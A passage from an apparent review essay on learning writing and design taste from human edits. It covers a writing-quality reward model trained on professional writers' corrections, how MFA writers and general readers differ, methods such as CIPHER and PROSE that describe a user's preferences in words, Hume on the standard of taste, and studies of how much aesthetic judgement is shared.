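To find out whether writers accept their colleagues' corrections, the researchers asked 12 of the 18 writers to rank three versions of a paragraph: a model's draft, the same model's edit of it, and another writer's edit. The writers didn't know which version was which and never judged paragraphs they had edited. They ranked their colleague's edit first 65 per cent of the time and the draft last 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that most of the edits followed a standard the group accepted. A stricter test would have used the judges' own prose, since it is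 easier to accept corrections to a machine's writing than to one's own.

The models' edited versions ranked second on average. They did equally well whether the model or a writer had chosen the passages to change, so finding the faults wasn't the main difficulty. The models were good at simplifying purple prose but poor at adding specific detail. One writer replaced "Her irritation slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm" with the character's thought that the noise meant somebody else was awake too. The model kept the sentence and added a "trance-like state".

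### A reward model trained on the edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs in a larger version of LAMP. They turned each pair into two kinds of task. In one, the reward model received both paragraphs and had to identify the edited one as better. In the other, it received a single paragraph and had to predict the writer's score. The most accurate reward model, a fairly small one based on the language model ModernBERT, was trained on both kinds of task, so it learned from explicit scores as well as edits.

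The researchers tested the reward model on five datasets. In each test, the model has to pick the better of two texts written for the same request, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table compares the reward model with Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text, and with o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025 that was not specially trained on the writers' edits.

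| Texts compared | Who decided which was better | Reward model | AI detector | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous authors' paragraphs and AI imitations | Nobody (the researchers assumed the author's was better) | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP drafts and edited versions | Professional writers | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Famous authors' paragraphs and MFA students' imitations | Nobody (the researchers assumed the author's was better) | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
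| AI answers to creative writing requests | Members of the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The AI detector averaged 65.0 per cent without any training in quality, so the reward model's average of 74.3 per cent may not show a good grasp of prose. The first row raises both averages considerably, because recognising the AI paragraph is enough to get full marks there. Without that row, the reward model averages 67.9 per cent and the detector 56.2 per cent.

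The LAMP row is harder for a detector because an edited version still contains much of the AI draft. The reward model did far better there, so it had learned more than a simple distinction between AI and human text. But it might still have done well just by counting AI mannerisms, since an edited version usually has fewer phrases like "a mix of pride and" than its draft.

The comparisons between famous authors and students rule out this shortcut, since people wrote both texts. The reward model picked the famous author 67.3 per cent of the time, while the detector's accuracy was close to chance. Luck is unlikely to explain the reward model's result, even with only 150 pairs. The model must have learned something about prose that also applies to human writing.

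However, o3 did just as well on these pairs, and so did the older models o1 (68.7 per cent) and GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt (67.3 per cent). They may have seen some of the famous passages in training, or may already have learned as much about literary prose as the edits could teach. The reward model clearly beat o3 only in the first row, where spotting the AI text is enough, and in the LAMP row, where o3 and o1 each agreed with the writers less than half the time. Most plausibly, the edits taught the reward model to mark down what these writers disliked in AI prose, which general models of the time didn't do, and little else.

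A version of the reward model trained only on the writers' scores averaged 73.4 per cent, compared with 67.7 for one trained only on pairs of drafts and edited versions. On the human-against-human pairs, the version trained on edits did better, with 67.0 per cent against 59.3. Training on edits may have helped with subtle differences, though a gap of eight points on 150 pairs could be partly chance. The writers had also just edited the paragraphs they scored, so their scores are not ordinary ratings.

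The researchers then tested the reward model's choices on new text. They trained GPT-4o and Llama to edit as the writers had, and generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts, which included fiction, non-fiction and marketing. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the edited version with the highest reward model score. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft.

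Across all pairs, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent when the scores were more than one point apart. An individual writer agreed with the scores about 55 per cent of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and about 80 per cent when it was more than three points. A larger gap therefore indicates a difference in quality that is clearer to these writers. AI models had written and edited all the texts, so the reward model couldn't have matched the writers' preferences by detecting human writing. But the nine writers came from leading American MFA programmes, so the test shows only that the reward model had learned a standard shared by people with this training, not whether anyone else shares it.

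### The setting the norms come from

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, cite the literary critic Mark McGurl, who describes "show, don't tell" as a slogan of American creative-writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s. "Find your voice" replaced it in the 1960s and 1970s. McGurl links such principles to changing beliefs about identity, work, gender and class, and thinks they have greatly influenced American fiction.

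Older fiction often breaks the rule. In the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, Mrs Bennet's conversation makes her silliness obvious, but Jane Austen still ends the chapter by telling us that she was "a woman of mean understanding, little information, and uncertain temper". An editor working from the seven categories could mark that as unnecessary exposition and cut one of the chapter's best lines.

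Training a model on one group's norms is acceptable if its users know whose norms they are. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, openly states that its model "inherently aligns with the consensus of the annotators" who supplied the data.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu gave their system a less specific name, "Writing Quality Reward Model", and other researchers have used the system as a general measure of writing quality. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) relies on the reward model's scores to test whether less predictable prose is also better. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) tried the scores on news articles. They correlated fairly well with the number of faults annotators marked (0.48), but only weakly with the annotators' overall verdict on whether an article was "slop",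 meaning low-quality AI text (0.25).

The researchers also trained a later version of the reward model on scores based on literary prestige. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. No reader had scored these paragraphs. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9, while the medians for AI models given short prompts ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. Most of the authors in this test were new to the reward model, so it had learned to recognise their kind of prose, but the researchers had decided in advance that this kind of prose deserved top marks.

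### What other readers prefer

More recent experiments have compared writers' judgments with those of general readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had MFA-trained writers and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. In one condition, the researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20 sample passages. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for 30 of the 50 authors, using each author's books. 28 MFA-trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

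The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

The two groups disagreed about the prompted models, whose prose had the kind of faults the LAMP writers corrected. The writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI ones. The paper also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. Similarly, in a 2026 experiment described in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026), readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them.

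Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed the same passages to 131 general readers and examined the reasons that readers gave. General readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images. One general reader asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Two writers separately criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. Other readers may see some of what trained writers call over-explaining as part of clarity.

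*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found a similar division in a reanalysis of five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The researchers fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences, using 17 measurable features of the stories. One cluster of readers, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone. But the experts and non-experts mostly rated different collections of stories, so some of the division may come from differences between the stories.

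### Local convention or real craft?

These results support the view that the LAMP edits spread one group's conventions. People from American MFA programmes made the edits, judged them and tested the reward model, while general readers often liked the prose that such people would correct. In public votes on AI answers, the reward model picked the answer the public preferred 51.0 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Noisy votes can't fully explain this, because o3 reached 59.6 per cent on the same pairs. A company that used this reward model to train a general writing assistant could impose a literary magazine's standards on people who want a clear email.

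There is also a good case that the edits record real craft. Some of the faults would trouble almost any reader, such as an accidental change of tense, which makes it harder to tell when things happened. Others become noticeable only through repetition. The word "unspoken" occurred in about 15 per cent of the AI paragraphs in LAMP. A reader who sees one such paragraph has no reason to mind, but an editor working through a batch of 25 soon notices, and someone who used the same assistant every day would too. A blind vote on a single passage can't measure this irritation.

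The fine-tuning results also support this case. Fine-tuning removed many of the mannerisms, and the share of AI passages that a detector could identify fell from 97 to 3 per cent. General readers' preference for AI rose from 57 to 70 per cent, when it should have weakened if they had liked the mannerisms. This isn't conclusive, since fine-tuning also taught the model each author's voice. The writers' change of mind is stronger evidence. They went from rejecting the AI passages to narrowly preferring them, against their professional interests, so they must have been objecting to features of the prose and not to its source.

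Some of the writers doubted their standards when they learned what they had chosen. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability", which is close to the reason general readers gave. Even professional writers may apply a different standard from the one they would defend.

The seven categories seem to differ in how widely readers share their norms. Norms about tense and sentence structure probably hold for most readers of English prose. The norm against exposition looks more like a convention of the writing programmes. The writers enforced it about as often in drafts they rated highly as in other drafts, and general readers value prose that is easy to follow. The norm against clichés is probably widespread, but people who read a lot will recognise more clichés.

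Researchers could test this by showing general readers, and writers trained in other countries and traditions, drafts alongside versions with only one category of edit applied. They should repeat the test after each person has read twenty paragraphs by the same model, to see whether that exposure changes the result. If every group prefers the edited versions in a category, a company could reasonably apply that norm for all its users. If only MFA graduates prefer them, the norm would be useful to someone writing for a literary magazine, but the model should not apply it by default.

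Such a test would need new drafts. The LAMP paragraphs come from 2024 models, and *Fabula* (2026) notes that the apparent creative writing skills of language models have improved with new releases. Writers may still object to clichés, but which phrases count as clichés changes as models and their readers change. A reward model trained on the old edits has learned to penalise "unspoken" and "a mix of pride and", but those edits contain no evidence about what current models overuse instead.

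## Putting the reasons behind edits into words

The three writers who removed the same simile gave different reasons, which their edited versions alone wouldn't have revealed. A language model can guess at such reasons by comparing a draft with its edited version and writing a short description of what the editor seems to prefer, such as "bullet points, brief". It then receives this description along with the next request. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change.

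The best-known method of this kind comes from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues. Misra and colleagues later used the paper's two writing tasks to train models on edits.

### How CIPHER describes an editor

Gao and colleagues call their setting PRELUDE. In each of 200 rounds, a user supplies a document, the system writes a summary or an email from it, and the user edits the result. The system tries to keep the total edit distance low by guessing the user's preference from earlier rounds.

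As in the later tests, GPT-4 plays a user whose hidden preferences depend on the type of document. This user wants news articles retold for young children in short, playful sentences, Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points, and film reviews as questions and answers. The summary task has five types of document and the email task has four. GPT-4 first decides whether a draft fits the hidden style and rewrites it only if it doesn't. Without this first step, it changed every draft, even those that already fit.

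The method itself, CIPHER, works as follows.

1. Find the one or five past documents most similar to the new one.
2. Take the descriptions stored with them and, if there are several, ask the language model to combine them into a short phrase.
3. Write the draft, with this phrase in the request.
4. Receive the edited version. If the user changed a lot, ask the model what the changes show about the user's preferences. If the user changed little or nothing, keep the phrase from step 2.
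5. Store the resulting description with the new document.

Step 4 treats lightly edited drafts separately because a model given two nearly identical texts will infer that the user has no preferences.

The table shows how many word fragments the simulated user changed over the 200 rounds. For methods with several versions, it shows the best version for each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
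| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Past edits shown to the model as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third on summaries and by 73 per cent on emails. It also processed less than half as much text as the method that showed the model past edits. Using one description for every type of document did worse on summaries than not learning at all, probably because a style that suits one type can be badly wrong for another.

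The last row shows how much editing a perfect description would have saved. CIPHER achieved 78 per cent of that saving on emails but only 37 per cent on summaries. Most of its failures on summaries occurred when the model described the edits. It often missed that the user wanted short sentences or a story told in the second person, even when the edits clearly showed it. Combining descriptions lost more detail. When some mentioned "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the model often kept only "narrative". CIPHER's prompt probably made this worse by instructing the model to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used", which discourages it from reporting anything unusual about a person's taste.

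The result on emails is harder to explain. Step 1 found emails of the right type only about 26 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance with four types. Descriptions taken from those emails should match the right type about as often. But the descriptions CIPHER used matched it in 36 to 49 per cent of rounds, depending on the version, so one of these measurements may be faulty.

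Seven people also compared CIPHER's summaries with those from the method that used past edits, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. The researchers told them which style to look for, so the comparison doesn't test whether CIPHER can discover a person's own taste.

### More precise descriptions

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, attribute some of the difficulty to PRELUDE's hidden preferences. Models write clearly by default, so a preference for "clear" text changes little. It is also uncertain what "skillful foreshadowing" would mean in a summary. In addition, the simulated user stops editing once a draft seems good enough, so the system can't distinguish an adequate draft from an excellent one.

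In PLUME, the benchmark introduced with the PROSE method, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, so the model's draft can't influence it. PROSE learns from these writing samples. It writes its own version of a text using its current description of the user's preferences, compares it with the user's version, revises the description and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's other samples don't support.

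On a scale where 0 means writing with no description and 100 means writing with the true one, a version of CIPHER adapted to learn from samples scored 40 and PROSE scored 73. A method that worked like CIPHER but used PROSE's better-worded prompts scored 61, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the prompts. Checking the description against other samples added less than 2 points.

Showing the model the user's samples without a description scored 84, and adding PROSE's description raised the score to 88. The descriptions must therefore have left out something that the samples contained. When GPT-4o did the writing, samples worked better for overall form, such as the style of a tweet, and descriptions worked better for tone, such as being "sharply critical". Sixteen people compared the resulting texts, and they preferred the combined method to samples alone 69 per cent of the time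 and to CIPHER 92 per cent of the time.

Learning from samples requires somebody to write them without help, which is the work people use a writing assistant to avoid. Edits require no extra work, but Baumler and colleagues found that edited drafts keep much of the model's style.

### When several descriptions fit

A precise description can still be wrong. Suppose a manager changes "I am really sorry for the very late reply" to "I am sorry for the late reply." She may want to be brief, to avoid intensifiers (words like "very" that only strengthen other words) or to sound formal. Ten more deletions of "very" and "really" would fit all three descriptions just as well. To tell them apart, we need an edit that fits some of the descriptions but not others.

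| Further edit | Be brief | Avoid intensifiers | Sound formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for the report" becomes "Thank you very much for the report" | Against | Against | For |
| "I would be grateful if you could send the file" becomes "Can you send the file?" | For | No evidence | Against |
| "The delivery was extremely late" becomes "The delivery was three weeks late" | Against | For | No evidence |

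The first of these edits makes the email longer and adds an intensifier, so formality is the only one of the three descriptions that explains it. Suppose the three were equally likely beforehand, and that someone who wants formality would make this edit 20 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under each of the other two descriptions. The probability that she wants formality then rises from 33 to 91 per cent.

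The third edit supports "avoid intensifiers", but it fits "be specific" better, and that description wasn't on the list. A system that compares descriptions can only choose among those it has generated.

CIPHER stores one phrase for each document, so it doesn't compare competing explanations of an edit. Suppose it infers "be brief" when the manager wants formality, and its next draft opens with "Got it, thanks." She finds this curt but is too busy to change it. Because she hardly edited the draft, CIPHER keeps "be brief", and the mistake can spread to similar emails. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the simulated user rewrites every draft it judges unsuitable, even when a busy person would leave it alone.

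One way to reduce this risk is to write down what changed and leave the interpretation for later. *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant that drafts outreach emails, prompts a model to describe the edit and its context in a single sentence, ignoring changes of content such as a corrected date. In the prompt's example, the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first asking Jack about available dates. A note like this fits both "be brief" and "sound informal", so later edits can still show which the user meant.

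### Asking the editor

A system can also ask the user for the reason behind an edit. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) adds such questions to coactive learning, in which the system adjusts the weights of known features after each edit. The system asks only when no set of weights could rank every edited version above its draft.

Suppose a trip-planning program scores trips only by how many museums and parks they include. In July, a traveller replaces a museum with a park, and in December she replaces a park with a museum. The first edit requires a higher weight for parks and the second a higher weight for museums, so no weights fit both. When the program prompts her to explain the second edit, she says she prefers indoor activities in winter. The program adds this as a feature with a weight of zero, then updates all the weights as usual. Weights of 1 for parks, 0 for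 museums and 2 for indoor activities in winter would rank both edited trips above their drafts.

The guarantee resembles the one for ordinary coactive learning:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (average of ξ + η) / α

Here, η is the part of an edit's improvement that comes from features the system doesn't yet know, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Good answers tend to reduce η, but more edits without answers may not.

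In a simulated test with 50 features, the method started with two and requested about 30 more. It typically found the best option after 41 rounds. A learner given all 50 features from the start needed 11 rounds, but one given 80 per cent of them, with no way to request the rest, never found the best option. The simulated users generally gave a true reason for their edits, and Teso and colleagues assumed that some interface would turn each reason into a feature.

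However, the method would not ask the manager any questions. Her deletions all fit "be brief", so no contradiction would prompt one, even if the description is wrong. A system could instead ask whenever two descriptions fit about equally well, but it would interrupt people more often.

Another option is to require a reason for every edit. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop in which four senior encyclopaedia editors worked with 20 AI answers to readers' questions. At one stage, they had to base each edit on an entry in a list of values, best practices and boundaries. The process led to twelve written rules, one of which is that an answer should signal how the system has interpreted the question. The requirement makes the reasons clear, but it excludes edits that an editor feels are right but can't justify from the list, which are the edits most likely to carry tacit norms.

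### A test with people

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with simulated and real editors. The editors adapted summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience such as young children or busy managers. The system learned nothing, used the last five edits as examples, or kept a running list of written preferences.

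In tests with GPT-4o as the editor, both learning methods did better than no learning after a single edit. With 30 people, the examples brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The written list did, but only eight people used it, and all of them seem to have mostly cut sentences. Its slow loading may also have driven away the more careful participants, so Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result.

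The written notes had obvious gaps. GPT-4o correctly noted that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but it didn't record the lengths, and later summaries got no shorter. The notes also contained very little about which parts people had removed or why.

The simulated editors were easier to learn from because their style was more extreme and more consistent. Their summaries for children averaged 157 word fragments, compared with 88 for people's. The study was small, excluded many participants and left out CIPHER's search for similar documents, so it doesn't show that CIPHER fails with people. But it is a good reason to expect smaller gains than the simulations suggest. Participants also wrote for an assigned audience, and their own taste may be harder to describe.

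### Words or weights

Describing a user's preferences in words takes far less data than training a model on their edits. CIPHER starts learning after one edit, whereas Misra and colleagues used thousands, more than most people will ever produce. Gao and colleagues add that training a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and might undo safety properties that the developer tested before release.

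The editor can also read a description and correct it. If the manager sees "be brief" in her settings, she can change it to "be formal" in seconds, while a trained model would need new examples to unlearn the mistake. *Promptile* (2026) treats such corrections as further feedback. It keeps the user's rewritten version of a stored preference and lowers the priority of preferences the user often rejects in similar situations. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model revises its own notes, for example replacing "avoid experimental language" with "embrace lexical anarchy" after new feedback.

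However, a description loses whatever the editor or the model can't put into words. A retoucher might write "warm skin tones, but not orange". A thousand of her edited photographs would show how warm she makes skin in different kinds of light, and a model could learn that pattern without naming it. If Sibley was right that no list of features guarantees a delicate or balanced result, a longer note wouldn't fully solve the problem. The same problem may partly explain the weak results from designers' written comments.

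The tests of CIPHER and PROSE can't measure this loss, because their simulated users also followed written preferences. A fair comparison with training would use real editors and give both approaches the same edits. Until someone runs one, a short description plus a few original examples seems the sensible choice for a single user, since that combination did best in the PROSE experiments.

Even an accurate description helps only if the model follows it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) tested six models on preferences taken from programmers' past corrections. The models satisfied 32 per cent of the preferences with no rules in the prompt, 55 per cent with all the rules there, and 70 per cent when the system also checked the work against each relevant rule. It is easy to check whether a program has deleted its temporary files, but much harder to check whether an email sounds warm. If a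 rule is clear but has no reliable check, *TellOnce* gives it to the model only as guidance, and it doesn't use ambiguous rules. Many aesthetic preferences would probably fall into one of these two groups.

### Products that learn from edits

Some commercial products already keep written notes of this kind. Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code describes an "auto memory", in which Claude writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences and reads them at the start of each session. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*, the feature is on by default and keeps a separate file of notes for each project.

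Email assistants rely more on finished messages. Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced drafts that match the tone and style of the user's earlier emails. Superhuman also bases its drafts on sent emails, and users can add a written description of their preferred style, greeting and sign-off. Neither company mentions comparing drafts with edited versions. If people send lightly edited AI drafts, their sent emails will contain more and more of the assistant's style, and the assistant may then learn that style as theirs.

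Fyxer, another email assistant, does claim to learn from edits. O'Callaghan writes in a company blog post, *How Fyxer learns your tone and writes emails in your voice*, that it starts with the user's last 300 sent emails, then learns when the user accepts a draft, edits a phrase or changes the sign-off. O'Callaghan doesn't explain whether Fyxer stores what it learns as notes, examples or changes to a model. The post reports that "power users" send 55 per cent of drafts unchanged, but these are the customers most likely to be satisfied, and some may send drafts they don't much like.

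Anthropic warns that Claude treats written instructions as context, may not always follow them, and may choose arbitrarily between two that conflict. The company advises users to write instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". This is sensible advice for code, but a designer who wants a page to feel calm may have no comparably concrete way to say so.

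## How much taste is shared

A note such as "likes a calm page" may describe one designer or nearly all of them. If most designers want calm pages, a developer can build that preference into a model for everyone, but if only one does, it belongs in her own settings. She may also have wanted a calm page only that day.

### Three parts of a judgement

Suppose a group of designers rates many screens from 1 to 10. We can write one designer's rating of one screen as

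rating = m + s + t + e

Here, m is the group's average over all the screens. The shared part, s, is how far the group's average for this screen lies above or below m. The personal part, t, is how far this designer's stable opinion of the screen differs from the group's. The error, e, is whatever would change if she rated the screen again, perhaps because she was tired or couldn't decide between a 6 and a 7. Across all the screens, the shared parts make up the group's standard, and the personal parts make up her individual taste.

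Say that m is 5 and the checkout screen averages 6, so s is 1. One designer gives it a 9, which is 3 points above the group average, but we can't tell from a single rating how much of that difference is taste and how much is error. A month later, when she has forgotten her answer, she rates the screen again. If she gives it another 9, the 3 points are probably mostly taste. If she gives it a 6, the first rating was probably at least partly error. Two ratings of one screen are still only a rough guide, so researchers collect second ratings of many screens.

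We can also look for taste without repeated ratings, by training a personal model on her past choices and testing it on new screens. Random errors have no pattern that would help predict new choices, so if the personal model predicts her choices better than a pooled model of the same kind, some of her differences from the group must be stable. If it doesn't, she may still have a stable taste that the model was too weak to learn. This test also misses a fondness for one particular picture, which would count as taste in a test based on repeated ratings.

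Both tests identify stable preferences, whether or not there are good reasons for them. For example, a designer with unusually sharp eyesight may always prefer pale grey text that many customers can't read. Her preference would count as individual taste, though most of her colleagues would call it a mistake.

### Hume on mistaken taste

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asks how a taste could be mistaken. He begins with a view that rules this out. It holds that a belief can be wrong because it refers to facts outside the mind, but a feeling refers only to itself, so a thousand people can each feel differently about a poem and all be right. On this view "each mind perceives a different beauty", and there is no point in looking for the real one.

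Hume agrees that beauty is a feeling and not a quality of the object, but he denies that all verdicts are therefore equally good. He says that calling John Ogilby, a minor poet, the equal of John Milton would be as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He observes that we accept that all tastes are equal only when the works are nearly equal.

Hume thought it just as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but many readers today would rank Bunyan higher. Hume could reply that he distrusts the fashions of any one period and gives more weight to lasting admiration, such as Homer's two thousand years of it.

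Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Hume thinks that the feeling of beauty likewise depends on real features of a work, which some people notice and others miss. A good judge has the delicacy to notice them, along with good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume takes the joint verdict of such judges as the standard of taste.

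Critics have called this circular, because it defines good works as the ones that good judges approve and recognises good judges by their approval of good works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a reply, going back to Peter Kivy, that we can identify the judges by the five qualities without looking at their verdicts on art. For example, we could test whether a retoucher can spot a slight green tint, and hide the photographer's name from her. This breaks the circle but leads to a regress, because somebody still has to decide how much delicacy is enough and which comparisons are right.

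Kivy's reply seems good enough for choosing editors, since several of the qualities have signs we can check. Choosing them this way doesn't guarantee that they will agree, or that their agreement will be free of prejudice. The writers who judged AI prose had plenty of practice, but they may also have picked up the same prejudices from their common training.

Hume expected some disagreement to remain among good judges. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume calls such differences blameless and traces them to temperament and to the customs of an age or country. But he treats prejudice and lack of practice as defects, and these can be just as stable as temperament, so t in the formula above includes both blameless differences and defects. To find out whether the designer's liking for pale text is blameless, we need other evidence, such as whether customers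 can read it.

### Faces, landscapes and artworks

Psychologists have measured private taste most carefully with faces. Many used to report that people largely agree about who is attractive, but Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that they had misread a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely one group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. Alpha can be high even when individuals barely agree. With 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, alpha is still 0.90. Similarly, a model trained on many people's pooled judgements can have a very stable target that suits few of them.

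The agreement between two people also has to be compared with each person's agreement with herself. If both correlations are 0.40, people agree with one another as much as their own consistency allows, and all their stable taste is shared. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both correlations for ratings of faces. When people rated gender, their own repeated ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's at 0.79, so the standard was nearly all shared. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for personal standards.

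Hönekopp had about 30 people rate 77 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7, then rate them again a week later in a new order. A second experiment had 31 judges rate 60 faces. Both the judges and the faces included Asian, Black and white people, to give private taste more chance to affect the ratings. In a third, 100 students rated 54 faces. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings came from each source. A few per cent of the variation came from differences between the two sessions.

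| Source of variation | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 34% | 26% | 33% |
| Private taste | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| Some judges rating all faces higher than others did | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| Error | 18% | 22% | 19% |

Private taste was about as strong as shared taste in all three experiments. Counting the third row as private taste would make it somewhat stronger, but a judge who gives low marks may just use the scale differently. Still, judges who gave lower ratings tended to look at the faces for less time, so some of them probably did like the faces less. Private taste had a large effect on single faces. In the second experiment, for example, one judge ranked the most popular face 30th out of 60.

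The balance between shared and private taste depends on which faces people see. When Hönekopp repeated the analysis with only the middling faces, private taste made up 84 per cent of the stable variation (leaving out the third row of the table). With only the most and least attractive faces, it made up 35 per cent. The amount of private taste was similar in the two sets, at 0.64 and 0.68 in the units of the analysis, while shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26. These results fit well with Hume's remark about Milton and Ogilby, that people agree about works that differ greatly in quality and follow their own taste when works are close.

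The same should apply to AI drafts. As a model stops producing bad screens, the remaining screens will be closer in quality, and designers will agree less about them even if their tastes haven't changed.

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared different kinds of image. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing they found the images and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) used the study's open data to measure agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

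| Images | Agreement with the rest of the group |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Private taste probably plays a larger part in judgements of art than in judgements of faces. The lower agreement about art could also arise if the artworks were closer to one another in quality than the faces were, but then people should have been less consistent with themselves too, because the stable differences among their ratings would have been smaller relative to their errors. Vessel and colleagues found similar self-consistency for all the types of image. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and the exteriors of buildings, and they again agreed more about landscapes.

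Their explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, whereas buildings and artworks mean different things to different people. Bruder and colleagues tested this idea on voices. They expected 62 listeners to agree most about lullabies, which exist in all cultures, less about pop and least about opera. Agreement was 0.51 for lullabies and 0.40 for pop, as they expected, but 0.49 for opera. The contrast between nature and culture therefore doesn't predict agreement very reliably. It still gives us some reason to expect plenty of private taste in judgements of screens, which are artefacts, though users may agree about whether a screen serves its purpose.

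### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured how much professional designers agree about mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code for the screens, with four designs for each of 100 descriptions, which makes six pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged every pair. They chose the better design and marked it as "better" or "much better", with no option for a tie. The task took each designer about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair.

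On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4 per cent of the time. Since two people who guessed would agree half the time, the usual correction for chance is

(0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248

The agreement figure of 0.248 is corrected for chance, so guessing would give 0 and perfect agreement would give 1. If all the pairs were equally contentious, 0.248 would mean that about three in four designers preferred the same screen in each pair. When the strength of the preference also had to match, the figure fell to about 0.11. Much of that drop comes from designers using the scale differently. One chose "much better" for about 94 per cent of pairs, and another for only one pair in 600.

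Agreement varied with the type of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72 per cent, and between 66 and 68 per cent for lists, phone dialling pads and search pages. For login pages, terms and conditions, cameras and media players, it was only 54 to 57 per cent. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree about structured screens with one clear main action and disagree about complex ones. This explanation fits cameras and media players but not login pages, which are very simple.

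Another possible explanation, suggested by Hönekopp's results, is that the models' login pages were all about equally good. Designers also said "much better" more often for the types of screen they agreed about, as we would expect if those designs differed more in quality. There were only about five descriptions for each of the 20 types, so the exact order of the types may not mean much.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices for 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. GPT-5 sorted the explanations into four themes.

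| Theme | Some designers preferred | Others preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of information | A calm screen with few options | A dense screen with everything in view |
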